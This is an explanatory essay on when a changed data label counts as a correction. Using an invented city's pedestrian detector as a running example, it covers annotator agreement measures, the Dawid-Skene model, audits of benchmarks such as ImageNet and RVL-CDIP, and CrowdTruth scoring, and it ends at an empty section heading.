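# Annotator disagreement and human adjudication as tests of correct concept labels

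## When a changed label counts as a correction

Data annotators label images, texts or other items so that a machine-learning system can learn from them. They follow written guidelines that define each category. A classifier trained on their labels then applies the categories to items that no person has looked at. A concept detector is a classifier that outputs yes or no for one concept, such as "pedestrian" or "hate speech". Developers retrain detectors regularly, and a retrained detector will usually disagree with its predecessor about some items. A common way to decide which version is right is to ask people to judge those items.

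Suppose a city runs a street camera with a pedestrian detector. The instructions for labeling its training data define a pedestrian as a person on foot and exclude cyclists. They contain no rule about electric scooters, which were rare when the city's engineers wrote the instructions. After retraining, the detector's label changes from no to yes on three stored images: a woman half hidden by a parked van, a man riding an electric scooter, and a cyclist. Each of these changes is a relabel, meaning a change in the label of an item that has not itself changed.

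These three relabels look alike in the city's log, but only one is a *correction*. The woman behind the van was on foot all along, so her old label was wrong under the concept as originally meant. The original concept left the scooter rider's case open, so the new label is a *refinement*, and the earlier answer of no was not an error. The cyclist's new label reflects a *changed standard*, or drift, because the old label was right under the original concept and changed only when the concept's boundary moved.

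A fourth possibility is that the changed label is a new mistake. This would be the case if the detector had also switched to yes on a passer-by's reflection in a shop window, because the old label was correct and no new boundary would explain the change.

| Image, relabeled from no to yes | By the original concept | By the concept now in use | Kind of relabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman half hidden by a van | yes | yes | correction |
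| Rider on an electric scooter | open | yes | refinement |
| Cyclist | no | yes | changed standard |
| Reflection in a shop window | no | no | new mistake |

The written instructions stand in here for "the concept as originally meant". Deciding what that phrase means in cases the instructions don't cover is a separate, hard question.

### The same image under different rules

Real guidelines cover cases like all four images. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2025) reprints the pedestrian rules of Waymo, the driverless-taxi company. Under these rules, annotators label anyone who is recognizable as a pedestrian and at least partly visible. They leave out reflections, posters and mannequins, and put cyclists in a separate class, but they count riders of electric kick scooters as pedestrians.

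Other projects treat the scooter rider differently. In *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025) worked through a simplified emergency-braking project in which a pedestrian is a live person on foot and anyone on a scooter, bike or skateboard is a "rider". They separate the two because scooters move faster than walkers, so a car has to brake earlier. The street-image dataset *MicroVision* (2026) has a separate class for the "e-scooterist".

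So changing the scooter rider's label from no to yes would be a correction under Waymo's rules. Under the braking project's rules, the old no was right, and in the invented city the change is a refinement. The pixels are identical in all three cases, so the image alone can't show which kind of change occurred. That depends on how the label relates to an earlier standard, so identifying it requires information about that standard.

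*Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) studies cases where the information is complete because someone has explicitly rewritten the rule that generates the labels. If a bank used to flag transactions above 5,000 units and now flags those above 3,000, the correct label changes only for the transactions in between, though the stored transactions themselves are the same. Given both rules, software can sort old records into those whose labels still hold, those whose labels it can recompute, and ambiguous ones that need a person. The city doesn't have two rules to compare. Its only written standard is the old one, and the detector's boundary moved in training without anyone there deciding to admit cyclists.

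Even a documented change can be hard to classify. *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of labeled terms from medical papers on prion disease, lists the changes between its early annotation practice and its final guideline. Annotators at first did not label "brain" as an anatomical location, but under the final guideline they do. Judged against the early practice, this is a change of standard. Yet a brain is plainly an anatomical location, and the dataset's creators would presumably have agreed from the start if asked, so the change looks like a correction of the guideline itself.

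Relabeling can also introduce new mistakes. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) rechecked the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, and found at least 18% of them missing or inaccurate. They had eleven people answer each question about each marked figure and collected more answers where people disagreed. Cheaper versions of the review did worse when compared with the resulting labels, and the team warns that low-quality rechecking may introduce more errors than it fixes.

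Their method also shows how a recheck can introduce its own definition. The team asked whether the figure was a real human and what the person was doing, rather than relying on the question "Is this a pedestrian?" They then multiplied the share of answers for "real human" by the share for walking, running or standing. "Riding or driving a vehicle" was a separate answer, so a scooter rider would tend to come out as a non-pedestrian, regardless of how KITTI's original annotators would have labeled one.

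### What a panel's approval leaves open

Annotation projects have two standard ways of turning several people's answers into one label. They can take a majority vote, or they can use adjudication, in which one or more people, often senior annotators or subject experts, review a disputed item and decide its label. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 interviews about annotation for self-driving cars, in which a quality expert said that a supervisor may alter an annotation because of a different interpretation. The interviews also revealed uncertainty over whether a construction worker is a pedestrian. Datasets often don't record why an adjudicated label changed, so if a supervisor changes the label on a construction worker, a later reader may be unable to tell whether the annotator made a mistake or the supervisor was applying a different rule.

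Suppose we show a panel of five the city's first three images and ask of each, "Is this a pedestrian?" The panel might well approve all three. The woman behind the van is an easy case. The man on the scooter is standing upright in the open, with no seat or shell. Members who think the camera is meant to protect people from cars may well include the cyclist, who also needs protection. They could make these judgments without having read the instructions, and a member who had read them might think the exclusion silly.

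The panel's approval is good evidence that each new label fits what these five people now understand by "pedestrian". This counts against the new label being a mistake, but it does very little to show whether the change was a correction, a refinement or a changed standard, because the new label would fit their current understanding in all three cases (see the third column of the table).

Certifying a correction means ruling out a new mistake, a refinement, and a changed standard, which require different evidence. Looking harder at the item helps rule out a new mistake, for example by checking a sharper copy or the next frame of the video, in which the woman steps out from behind the van. Ruling out a refinement or a changed standard requires evidence about the past, such as the old instructions, the examples that came with them, or the labels annotators gave to similar items at the time.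 Peng and colleagues propose recording, for every annotated batch, the guideline version in force when annotators labeled it. A panel asked only which label is correct now does not provide this evidence, however careful its members are.

### Measuring agreement

Teams often defend a panel's verdict by citing how well its members agree. Raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label, is a poor guide because some of it would occur even if both labeled arbitrarily. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) gives an extreme example in which annotators search for gene-renaming passages in a text of over 19,000 words and symbols, about 200 of which qualify. Two annotators who marked entirely different sets of 200 would still agree on about 98% of the text.

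Chance-corrected agreement deals with this by asking how far annotators agree beyond what their overall labeling rates would produce. With $A_o$ for observed agreement and $A_e$ for the agreement expected by chance, the general form is

$$\frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

The numerator is the annotators' agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, and the denominator is the largest value that difference could take. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

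*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives a small worked example of two people labeling utterances. Here, the same figures describe two people judging whether each of 100 street images shows a pedestrian.

| | Annotator A: yes | Annotator A: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator B: yes | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Annotator B: no | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

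The two annotators agree on 20 + 50 images, so $A_o$ is 0.70. Annotator A answers yes 30% of the time and B 40%. If their answers were independent, both would say yes on 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of images and no on 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, so $A_e$ is 0.54. The coefficient is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which means the observed agreement is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

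This version, which keeps each annotator's own rate of yes answers, is Cohen's kappa. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − $D_o$/$D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, calculated from everyone's labels pooled together. In the example, 70 of the 200 labels are yes, and two labels drawn at random from the pool differ with probability 0.457, so alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.457, or about 0.34. This is very close to kappa, but alpha has the advantage that it can handle any number of annotators and missing labels, and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. Computational linguists commonly accept values above 0.8 as reliable.

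"Chance" in these formulas is a modeling choice. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, stress that nobody observes expected agreement separately; it follows from an assumption about how people would label if they shared no understanding of the task. The choice matters most when one answer is rare. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in chatbots' medical answers, alpha was low for the first annotators and for both groups of reviewers, although their raw agreement was moderate to high. Because agreement among its adjudicators was low, the study treated their judgments as another perspective on the data rather than as the canonical truth.

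### Agreement without correctness

High agreement shows that a labeling process is repeatable, which Artstein calls necessary but not sufficient for correct labels. For example, 100 images from the city's camera might include 20 of people on foot, 10 of cyclists and 70 of neither. Two annotators who both missed the instruction to exclude cyclists would label the same 30 images yes. Their kappa would be 1, even though a third of their yes labels would be wrong by the original instructions. If one of them then read the instructions properly and changed the cyclist labels to no, the labels would improve but kappa would fall to about 0.74.

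Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022) describe a general form of this failure in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, where annotators can share a reading of the guidelines that the guidelines' author never intended. The common remedy, they note, is to check that annotators agree and then sample the agreed labels to see whether they match what the project wanted. For the city's detector, the second step requires someone who knows what the original concept was meant to cover, and a panel recruited after the retraining may not include such a person.

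Annotators can make the same mistake because an item is hard to see. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* that occlusion or poor resolution can mislead even skilled and attentive annotators, and a woman half hidden by a van presents this problem. Working conditions can also produce shared mistakes. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes crowdworkers who suppress their own reading of an item because requesters reject, and do not pay for, answers that depart from instructions. The review also warns of anchoring when people check a model's output instead of labeling from scratch, as panel members do if they can see the detector's new label before they answer. Artstein requires annotators to work independently for a related reason, since agreement reached by discussing a case does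 not show that the guidelines alone would have led each person to the same label.

A good overall score can also hide poor agreement on particular categories. In a hypothetical example from Artstein, two annotators sort 100 questions and 100 statements into requests for information, offers and assertions. Alpha is about 0.70 for the whole set, but 0.06 within the questions and 0.19 within the statements. The annotators can tell a question from a statement but can hardly identify an offer. Relabeled items will often be borderline, and a good score over thousands of clear cases is weak evidence that annotators agree on them.

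Comparing the panel with existing labels can also mislead. A reference standard is the set of labels against which a project scores its annotators or detectors, and those labels can break the project's own rules. Vats and colleagues found that Waymo's published pedestrian labels often departed from Waymo's guidelines, so they hand-picked 101 images whose labels complied. A detector that followed the guidelines would lose points for doing so if it were scored against the uncorrected labels.

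### Five views of what makes a label right

Anyone who accepts the panel's verdict on the cyclist assumes some view of what makes a label correct. One view is that every item has a single true label and that disagreement is error, which statistical models of rater error can help remove. A second view treats disagreement as information, because people can have valid reasons for different labels and a single verdict discards those reasons. A third is that experts should decide the label after discussing the case with one another. A fourth is that the correct label is the one an idealized labeler would give, with better information, more time and fewer biases than any actual panel. A fifth is that an authorized ruling makes the label correct, as an umpire's call makes a batter out.

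## The view that disagreement is error around one true label

Many labeling questions are factual. When a camera recorded a woman behind a van, she was either on foot or not, and two annotators who disagree about this can't both be right. The view that disagreement is error starts from cases like this. It holds that every item has one true label, that annotators miss it at measurable rates, and that enough independent judgments will recover it.

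The arithmetic behind majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the 1780s. If each annotator is right about a yes-or-no question 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of five is right about 84% of the time, a vote of 11 about 92%, and a vote of 25 about 98%.

Large crowds reproduce official labels when the categories are simple. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs sorted into ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and a later project gathered about 50 votes on each test image. Guo (2026) reports in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that the most common vote differs from the official label on only 0.8% of these images. Such agreement would be hard to explain unless most of the images plainly showed a frog, a truck, or another of the ten classes.

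If each image has one true label and disagreement is error, a panel's verdict on a relabel is more evidence about the true label. A split panel then means that the image is hard or that somebody was careless, and the remedy is to ask more annotators or better ones.

### Weighting raters by accuracy

Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* that majority voting implicitly assumes annotators are equally reliable and make their mistakes independently. When some annotators are much more reliable than others, the majority's label can be the wrong one to choose.

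For example, three annotators judge a dim image from a street where half of all images show a pedestrian. One of them is right 90% of the time, whatever the image shows, and the other two are right 60% of the time. The best annotator answers yes and the others answer no, so the majority label is no. But a yes from the best annotator is nine times as likely if there is a pedestrian as if there isn't (0.9 against 0.1), while a no from either of the others is only two thirds as likely (0.4 against 0.6). The odds that the image shows a pedestrian are therefore

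$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}=9\times\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2=4$$

or four to one, a probability of 0.8. It would take six of the weaker annotators, all answering no, to outweigh the best one. The base rate matters as well. If only one image in five showed a pedestrian, the odds would start at one to four, and the same three answers would bring them to even.

This calculation needs the annotators' accuracies, which a project could measure by scoring their labels against an answer key. But the project usually has no answer key, because it hired the annotators to produce one.

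### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The statisticians Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied this problem in medical records, where several people may record the same fact about a patient differently and nobody knows the true answer. They estimated the true labels and the observers' error rates together.

In their model, each item $i$ has a hidden true label, and a share $\pi(k)$ of all items have the true label $k$. Each rater $r$ has a confusion matrix $A_r$, a table whose entry $A_r(\ell,k)$ is the probability that the rater gives label $\ell$ when the true label is $k$. For the pedestrian detector this is a two-by-two table, so it can describe someone who rarely misses a pedestrian but often answers yes to a mannequin. The model assumes that the raters' answers are independent of one another given the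 true label.

The estimation starts from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the share of votes for each, and then alternates between two steps. In the expectation step, it takes the current confusion matrices as correct and computes the probability $q_i(k)$ that item $i$ has true label $k$, given the label $\ell_{ir}$ that each rater gave it:

$$q_i(k)=\frac{\pi(k)\prod_r A_r(\ell_{ir},k)}{\sum_{k'}\pi(k')\prod_r A_r(\ell_{ir},k')}$$

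This is the same calculation as for the dim image, written for any number of raters and labels. The maximization step takes these probabilities as correct and re-estimates each confusion matrix from the items that the rater labeled:

$$A_r(\ell,k)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,\ell_{ir}=\ell} q_i(k)}{\sum_i q_i(k)}$$

A rater's estimated hit rate is 45/50, or 0.9, if the pedestrian probabilities of the images they labeled add up to 50 and the images they answered yes to account for 45 of that. The shares $\pi(k)$ become the averages of the new probabilities. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the procedure is guaranteed only to reach a local optimum, so a poor starting guess can lead to a poor answer.

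Annotators' accuracy can be estimated from their labels alone, because it affects how often they agree. For a rater with accuracy $p_r$, $a_r = 2p_r - 1$ measures how far the rater beats a coin toss. Two raters who err independently agree with probability $(1 + a_r a_s)/2$. In the example, the values of $a$ are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, so the best annotator agrees with each of the others on 58% of images, and those two agree with each other on 52%. These agreement rates alone give the products $a_r a_s$ as 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so $a_1^2 = 0.16 \times 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64$. The best annotator therefore has $a_1 = 0.8$, an accuracy of 0.9.

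But it also gives $a_1 = -0.8$. If the three annotators were right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time, and every true label were the reverse of what we thought, they would produce exactly the same labels. The data can't rule this out, so the model needs an outside assumption, normally that annotators are right more often than wrong.

Projects still use the method, and some supply this outside information explicitly. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combines the labels of two language models in this way. Two raters yield only one agreement rate, which is not enough to determine two accuracies. The researchers started the estimation from 400 human labels and set its prior assumptions to favor accurate raters.

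### What audits of existing labels find

A label-error audit applies the same view to a dataset that already has labels. A model flags items whose recorded labels conflict with its predictions, and people recheck those items.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) audited four datasets that record whether a generated text, such as a summary, is factually consistent with its source. They drew 160 items from each and had an ensemble of language models label them under four differently worded prompts. The ensemble's label differed from the original on 17.5% to 39.4% of items, depending on the dataset. Two of the researchers then judged the disputed items independently, in random order, without seeing either label. They concluded that between 6.2% and 21.2% of the original labels were wrong. They agreed with the ensemble more often when its confidence was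 higher, and when its confidence exceeded 95%, over two thirds of the labels it contradicted were errors. The team kept every original label that the ensemble agreed with, so any mistakes the models shared with the original annotators remained.

On the 222 items that both experts judged, their raw agreement was initially 75.7% and their chance-corrected agreement (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.486. After they discussed the items they disagreed on in a reconciliation phase, raw agreement rose to 93.2% and kappa to 0.851. Of the labels that changed, 69.3% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent".

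Nahum and colleagues explain the lopsidedness by noting that contradictions are easy to overlook, so one expert had often found something the other had missed. This fits the one-truth view well, because an expert who missed a real contradiction should give way once it is pointed out, and the one who found it has no reason to withdraw it. However, the labels would have moved in the same direction if the two experts had settled on a stricter reading of "consistent" while they talked.

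The audit's examples include both kinds of case. One source text says a man called David was born with his twin Charles, and the generated version mentions a "twin father". A careful reader will see the mistake. Another source reports that police stopped a 15-year-old who was driving a tractor as a taxi for drunk friends, and the generated summary has him driving a taxi. The experts changed the original label from "consistent" to "inconsistent". This case seems to depend on whether the word "taxi" covers a tractor used as one, which more careful reading wouldn't settle.

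Several judges can agree on a wrong label if they read carelessly and all miss the same buried contradiction. In the same study, the team also hired three crowdworkers per item and rejected almost half of their submissions for poor quality. Even so, among the items that all three remaining workers called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original labels and the experts.

Audits of larger benchmarks find error rates in a similar range. Guo used two independent human relabelings of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. The original labels were wrong for 11.1% of the images according to one relabeling and 15.7% according to the other. Errors were more common among the images an audit would target. When all 66 classifiers in one group disagreed with the original label, that label was wrong in 61% of the cases the relabelers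 could decide.

The two relabelings agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the images. Given those two error rates, this is a kappa of only about 0.40. The three percentages imply that both relabelings reject the original label on roughly 6% of images and only one rejects it on 14%. They differ partly because the relabelers had different tasks. In one project they drew a box around every object they noticed and named it, and in the other they accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. A dataset can contain thousands of mistakes, but which labels count as mistakes depends a good deal on the task the relabelers are given.

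The error count for KITTI's pedestrians depends on similar choices. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) finds that most of KITTI's label errors involve small objects, so the total changes with the minimum height at which a figure counts. It also changes with how many annotators must call the figure a pedestrian. The paper acknowledges that there is no definitive way to determine the true set of label errors. In the audit by Penquitt and colleagues, even the best automated detection methods missed up to 66% of the errors.

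The most thorough recent audit, reported in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), covered all 400,000 scanned pages in the standard benchmark for sorting documents into types such as letters, memos and invoices. Seven student volunteers checked every page, without flagging any first, over about two years, and the project lead reviewed every label they rejected or were unsure about. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, almost nine times the error rate reported for the best classifier on the same benchmark. The share of wrong labels was 1.5% for résumés and 31.3% for letters.

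| Dataset | Labels judged wrong | What the judgment rests on |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.8% | most common of about 50 votes |
| Four text-consistency datasets | 6.2% to 21.2% | two experts, on items that language models disputed |
| RVL-CDIP documents | 10.5% | criteria written by the auditors |
| ImageNet validation images | 11.1% or 15.7% | one of two human relabelings |
| KITTI pedestrians | at least 18% missing or inaccurate | repeated crowd answers to simpler questions |

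Corrections on this scale change which models rank highest. On the text-consistency items, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83% when Nahum and colleagues scored it against the corrected labels. A smaller model they had trained on the original labels fell from second to eighth of nine, apparently because it had learned the errors along with the task. Some audits now allow for items that recheckers can't settle. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) mentions one, HLE-Verified, that separates verified and revised items from uncertain ones.

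### When raters share the same error

The main objection to the one-truth view is that the inferred label may not be the true one. Dawid and Skene's model infers the label that best explains the raters' answers, assuming that the raters err independently. If they share a bias, or have all adopted a new standard, the model cannot represent this and outputs their shared answer as the true label.

Of the 100 street images used earlier to illustrate kappa, 20 show people on foot, 10 show cyclists and 70 show neither. Four annotators have started counting cyclists as pedestrians, while a fifth follows the original instructions, which exclude them. None of the five makes any other mistake. From these labels, the Dawid-Skene method estimates that 30 images show pedestrians, that the four annotators make no errors, and that the fifth misses a third of the pedestrians.

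Under the original instructions, 20 images show pedestrians, and each of the four annotators wrongly answers yes on one in eight of the rest. The model can express this account, but it fits the labels about $10^{39}$ times worse, because four people making independent mistakes at that rate would almost never make them on the same ten images. The only explanation the model allows for this overlap is that those ten images do show pedestrians.

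Knowing the error rates doesn't help either. Suppose the city scores the four annotators against its old labels and finds, correctly, that each answers yes to every person on foot and to one in eight of the other images. A new picture of a cyclist arrives, and all four answer yes. The odds that it shows a pedestrian start at one to four, and each yes multiplies them by eight, so they end at $8^4/4$, or 1,024 to one. The model therefore gives the cyclist a 99.9% probability of being a pedestrian.

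Hiring more annotators from the same pool would increase confidence in the estimate without making it more accurate. The small benefit of a large panel is clearest with language models, which researchers can run by the dozen. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label sentence pairs in three tasks and found that their mistakes overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes. People may well share fewer mistakes than language models do, but annotators who read the same guidelines or learned a word in the same place are not independent either.

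Defenders can reply that the independence assumption is optional. Ibrahim and colleagues describe extensions that give each item its own difficulty, so that every annotator's answers count for less on harder items. These extensions help with images that are hard to see, such as the woman behind the van, but they help less with the cyclist, whom everyone sees clearly and, under the new standard, labels without hesitation.

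The same problem occurs in a real dataset, RVL-CDIP. Common audit software flags a label when a model trained on the dataset confidently predicts a different one. Larson and Leach explain that this fails when errors are frequent and consistent, because the model learns the mistaken convention and confidently reproduces it. RVL-CDIP includes placeholder pages that read "image not available online", and most are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that the researchers trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set, including 11 that had other labels. Such an audit would have flagged those 11 and left the other 43 unflagged.

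Larson and Leach concluded that they needed people to review every page, but the benchmark's creators had never published a standard for reviewers to follow. The auditors therefore wrote their own criteria, based on what each category mostly contained. Scanned checks, for instance, made up 8.8% of the "budget" pages in the first review and 3.8% of the "invoice" pages, so the auditors assigned checks to "budget". They say they described the categories as they found them and did not try to reconstruct what the creators intended.

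The 10.5% includes different kinds of relabeling. A placeholder page is not an advertisement under any interpretation, so removing that label is a correction. Moving a check from "invoice" to "budget" looks more like a refinement, since there was no rule for where checks belong and the auditors chose the label that was already more common. Of the relabeled letters, 83.9% became memos, and the auditors describe the boundary between letters and memos as frequently unclear.

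### Splitting disagreement into its sources

The measurement framework of Chew and colleagues is an attempt to keep what is sound in the one-truth view while testing whether it applies. They borrow from survey research and psychological testing, where a recorded answer is a true value plus error. For annotation, they write the tendency of annotator $i$ to label item $j$ correctly on occasion $t$ as

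$$Y^*_{ijt}=\mu_j+\beta_j+\rho_i+\sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the item's true label and the other terms are sources of error: $\beta_j$ is the item's difficulty, $\rho_i$ is a lasting tendency of the annotator, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is passing noise such as tiredness. To allow for people who have valid reasons to differ, they replace the single truth with $\mu_{ij}=\mu_j+\delta_{ij}$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is the annotator's own stable reading of the item. An annotator can then be wrong by their own standard, for example by overlooking a word, even if that standard differs from everyone else's.

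In one diagnostic, people judge one another's labels. A statistical model estimates the probability that judge $k$ accepts the label annotator $i$ gave item $j$, and divides the variation in acceptance among items, annotators, judges and annotator-judge pairs. If there is one shared truth and some items are just hard, most of the variation should lie between items. If there are several coherent readings, certain pairs should consistently accept each other's labels and reject other people's.

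They tried this on a dataset in which four annotators had labeled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had written down their reasons. Two months later the same four judged all the labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. The overall chance of acceptance was about 90%. The variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between items, 0.23 between pairs and 0.02 between annotators.

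Chew and colleagues conclude that several individual truths describe this task better than one shared truth, but their results are less clear. By their account, if truths are individual, variation between annotators and between pairs should far exceed variation between items. Here it is much smaller than the variation between items. Its largest component shows only that some judges accept more labels than others, which could just reflect how strict they are. Variation between pairs is above zero, but the four people form only 16 pairs, counting each person's judgments of their own labels.

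A second piece of evidence comes from ambiguous items, where the odds that an annotator departed from the consensus label were about nine times as high as on other items. Yet the odds that annotators later rejected their own labels were about a third lower on those items. If the departures had been mistakes, we would expect people to reject them later. But some of this pattern follows from how the study defines ambiguity. It counts an item as ambiguous when the judges accepted more than one label for it, so an annotator who stands by an unusual label helps to make the item ambiguous.

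The framework describes the diagnostic's result as "evidence toward, not a proof of" valid variation. Two people may agree because they use the same shortcut or trained on the same examples. A split between two groups may mean that one has expertise the other lacks.

The diagnostic has a further limit when applied to relabels. The true label in these equations, $\mu_j$, has no time index, and the diagnostic uses disagreement among the current judges. If all of them have started to count cyclists as pedestrians, they accept each other's labels for cyclists, and the remaining variation comes from images that are hard to see. The results then match the pattern expected from a single true label.

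## The view that disagreement is information

Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued in *Truth Is a Lie* that when two people read a sentence carefully, understand every word and still label it differently, often neither has made a mistake. On the one-truth view, at least one of them has. To collect training data for medical software, Aroyo and Welty asked medical experts and paid online workers how two highlighted terms in a sentence relate, such as whether a drug treats a disease or causes it.

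One sentence links gadolinium agents, which some patients receive before an MRI scan, to a disease called nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some annotators labeled the relation "cause" and others "side effect". Under the definitions, a cause must be sufficient for its effect, while a side effect is a condition that may arise from a drug. Most experts couldn't tell which of the two the sentence expressed, and Aroyo and Welty concluded that the correct label is a matter of opinion. A defender of the one-truth view could answer that "side effect" is right because nothing in the sentence indicates that gadolinium is sufficient for the disease, but this relies on a distinction that hardly any reader draws.

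The article disputes seven "myths" of annotation, most of which concern correctness. They include the beliefs that there is one truth, that disagreement is a sign of bad data, that detailed guidelines improve labels, that experts label better than other people, and that labels stay valid once collected.

Detailed guidelines reduce disagreement, but Aroyo and Welty think they often do so by making people choose labels they don't believe. Their example comes from the rules of a 2002 project, which told annotators to treat geographic relations as static. Under those rules, a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" is labeled as placing her in the capital, although it seems to mean that she has left. The label follows the guideline but is wrong in ordinary English. If the city's instructions contained a rule like this, a panel that overturned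 it might restore the concept the engineers intended.

The evidence about experts is more mixed. One sentence says a physician was the first to identify the relationship between hemophilia and hemophilic arthropathy, a joint disease. Medical experts labeled this "causes" because they knew that hemophilia causes the joint disease. The online workers didn't, since the sentence doesn't say so. With 30 workers per sentence, the crowd's labels covered 91% of the experts' labels, while the experts agreed with one another on only 30% of sentences. Overall accuracy was 0.81 for the crowd and 0.79 for the experts, but the experts did much better on "symptom" (0.79 against 0.63) and much worse on "associated with" (0.31 against 0.87). These accuracy scores require an answer key, but the article denies that there is one.

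### Workers, items and label schemes

Aroyo and Welty trace disagreement to the item, the label scheme and the worker. They adapt these three sources from an old account of meaning that links a sign, the thing it refers to and the person interpreting it.

Annotators may disagree because a worker is careless or clicks at random to collect the payment. They may also disagree because an item is vague. One example sentence says that people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. A reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't state it, and some workers chose "treats" while others chose "prevents". Everyone chose "treats" for a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment. Disagreement can also arise when the label scheme contains a distinction that the items rarely express, such as the one between "cause" and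 "side effect".

A split vote on one item could come from any of these causes, so telling them apart requires looking across many items. A worker who disagrees with everyone across items is probably the source of the disagreement. If otherwise reliable workers disagree about a sentence, the sentence is probably vague.

### The CrowdTruth scores

In *CrowdTruth 2.0*, Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) turned this reasoning into formulas. They represented worker $i$'s answer to item $u$ as a vector $x_{iu}$ with one entry per label. The entry $x_{iu}(a)$ is 1 if the worker chose label $a$ and 0 otherwise. Adding the workers' vectors gives the item's vector $X_u$, which counts the votes for each label.

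The method gives a quality between 0 and 1 to every worker ($W_i$), every item ($U_u$) and every label ($L_a$). It compares two vectors with a cosine in which clearer labels count for more:

$$\cos_L(x,y)=\frac{\sum_a L_a\,x(a)\,y(a)}{\sqrt{\sum_a L_a\,x(a)^2\;\sum_a L_a\,y(a)^2}}$$

If each worker chooses a single label, this is 1 for two workers who chose the same one and 0 for two who didn't. Item quality is the average agreement between pairs of workers, with better workers weighing more:

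$$U_u=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}W_iW_j\cos_L(x_{iu},x_{ju})}{\sum_{i\neq j}W_iW_j}$$

Worker quality multiplies a worker's average agreement with other individuals by the same worker's average agreement with everyone else's pooled votes:

$$W_i=\frac{\sum_{j,u}W_jU_u\cos_L(x_{iu},x_{ju})}{\sum_{j,u}W_jU_u}\times\frac{\sum_u U_u\cos_L(x_{iu},\,X_u-x_{iu})}{\sum_u U_u}$$

Because unclear items have a low $U_u$, a worker loses little by dissenting on a vague sentence. Label quality (which CrowdTruth calls annotation quality) starts from the chance $P_a(i\mid j)$ that worker $i$ chooses label $a$ on an item where worker $j$ has chosen it, and averages this over pairs of workers:

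$$P_a(i\mid j)=\frac{\sum_u U_u\,x_{iu}(a)\,x_{ju}(a)}{\sum_u U_u\,x_{ju}(a)},\qquad L_a=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}W_iW_j\,P_a(i\mid j)}{\sum_{i\neq j}W_iW_j}$$

Each quality depends on the other two. The software therefore sets them all to 1, recalculates them, and repeats until they stop changing, much as Dawid and Skene's method alternates between its two steps. The result is a score for every label on every item, equal to the quality-weighted share of workers who chose it:

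$$S(u,a)=\frac{\sum_i W_i\,x_{iu}(a)}{\sum_i W_i}$$

Suppose 15 workers read the DDT sentence, and 10 choose "treats", 4 choose "prevents" and 1 chooses "none". With every quality still at 1, the label scores are 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. Of the 105 possible pairs of workers, 45 agree on "treats" and 6 on "prevents", so the item's quality is 51/105, or about 0.49. Now suppose the worker who chose "none" answered more or less at random in the rest of the job and has a quality of 0.1, while the other 14 each have 0.8. The label scores become 0.71, 0.28 and 0.01, and the item's quality rises to 0.55. A majority vote would have recorded only "treats". The weighted scores give the careless vote almost no influence but still reflect the four votes for "prevents", and the middling item quality marks the sentence as vague.

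The four votes for "prevents" keep their weight only because those workers agree with the others on other items. If the same people split 10, 4 and 1 on every item, one round of recalculation would give the ten workers a quality of 0.58, the four 0.06 and the last worker 0. The score for "prevents" would then fall from 0.27 to 0.04, and further rounds would push it toward zero. So CrowdTruth preserves occasional disagreement much better than consistent disagreement from the same minority.

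The city's cyclists fall between these extremes. In the earlier example, four of five annotators had started to count cyclists as pedestrians, and the Dawid-Skene method treated the fifth annotator's dissent as error. CrowdTruth gives each cyclist a score of about 0.82 for yes and 0.18 for no, because the fifth annotator agrees with the others on the remaining 90 images. A later reader could see from these scores that somebody dissented, but not that the dissenter was the one following the instructions.

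### A test against majority vote and experts

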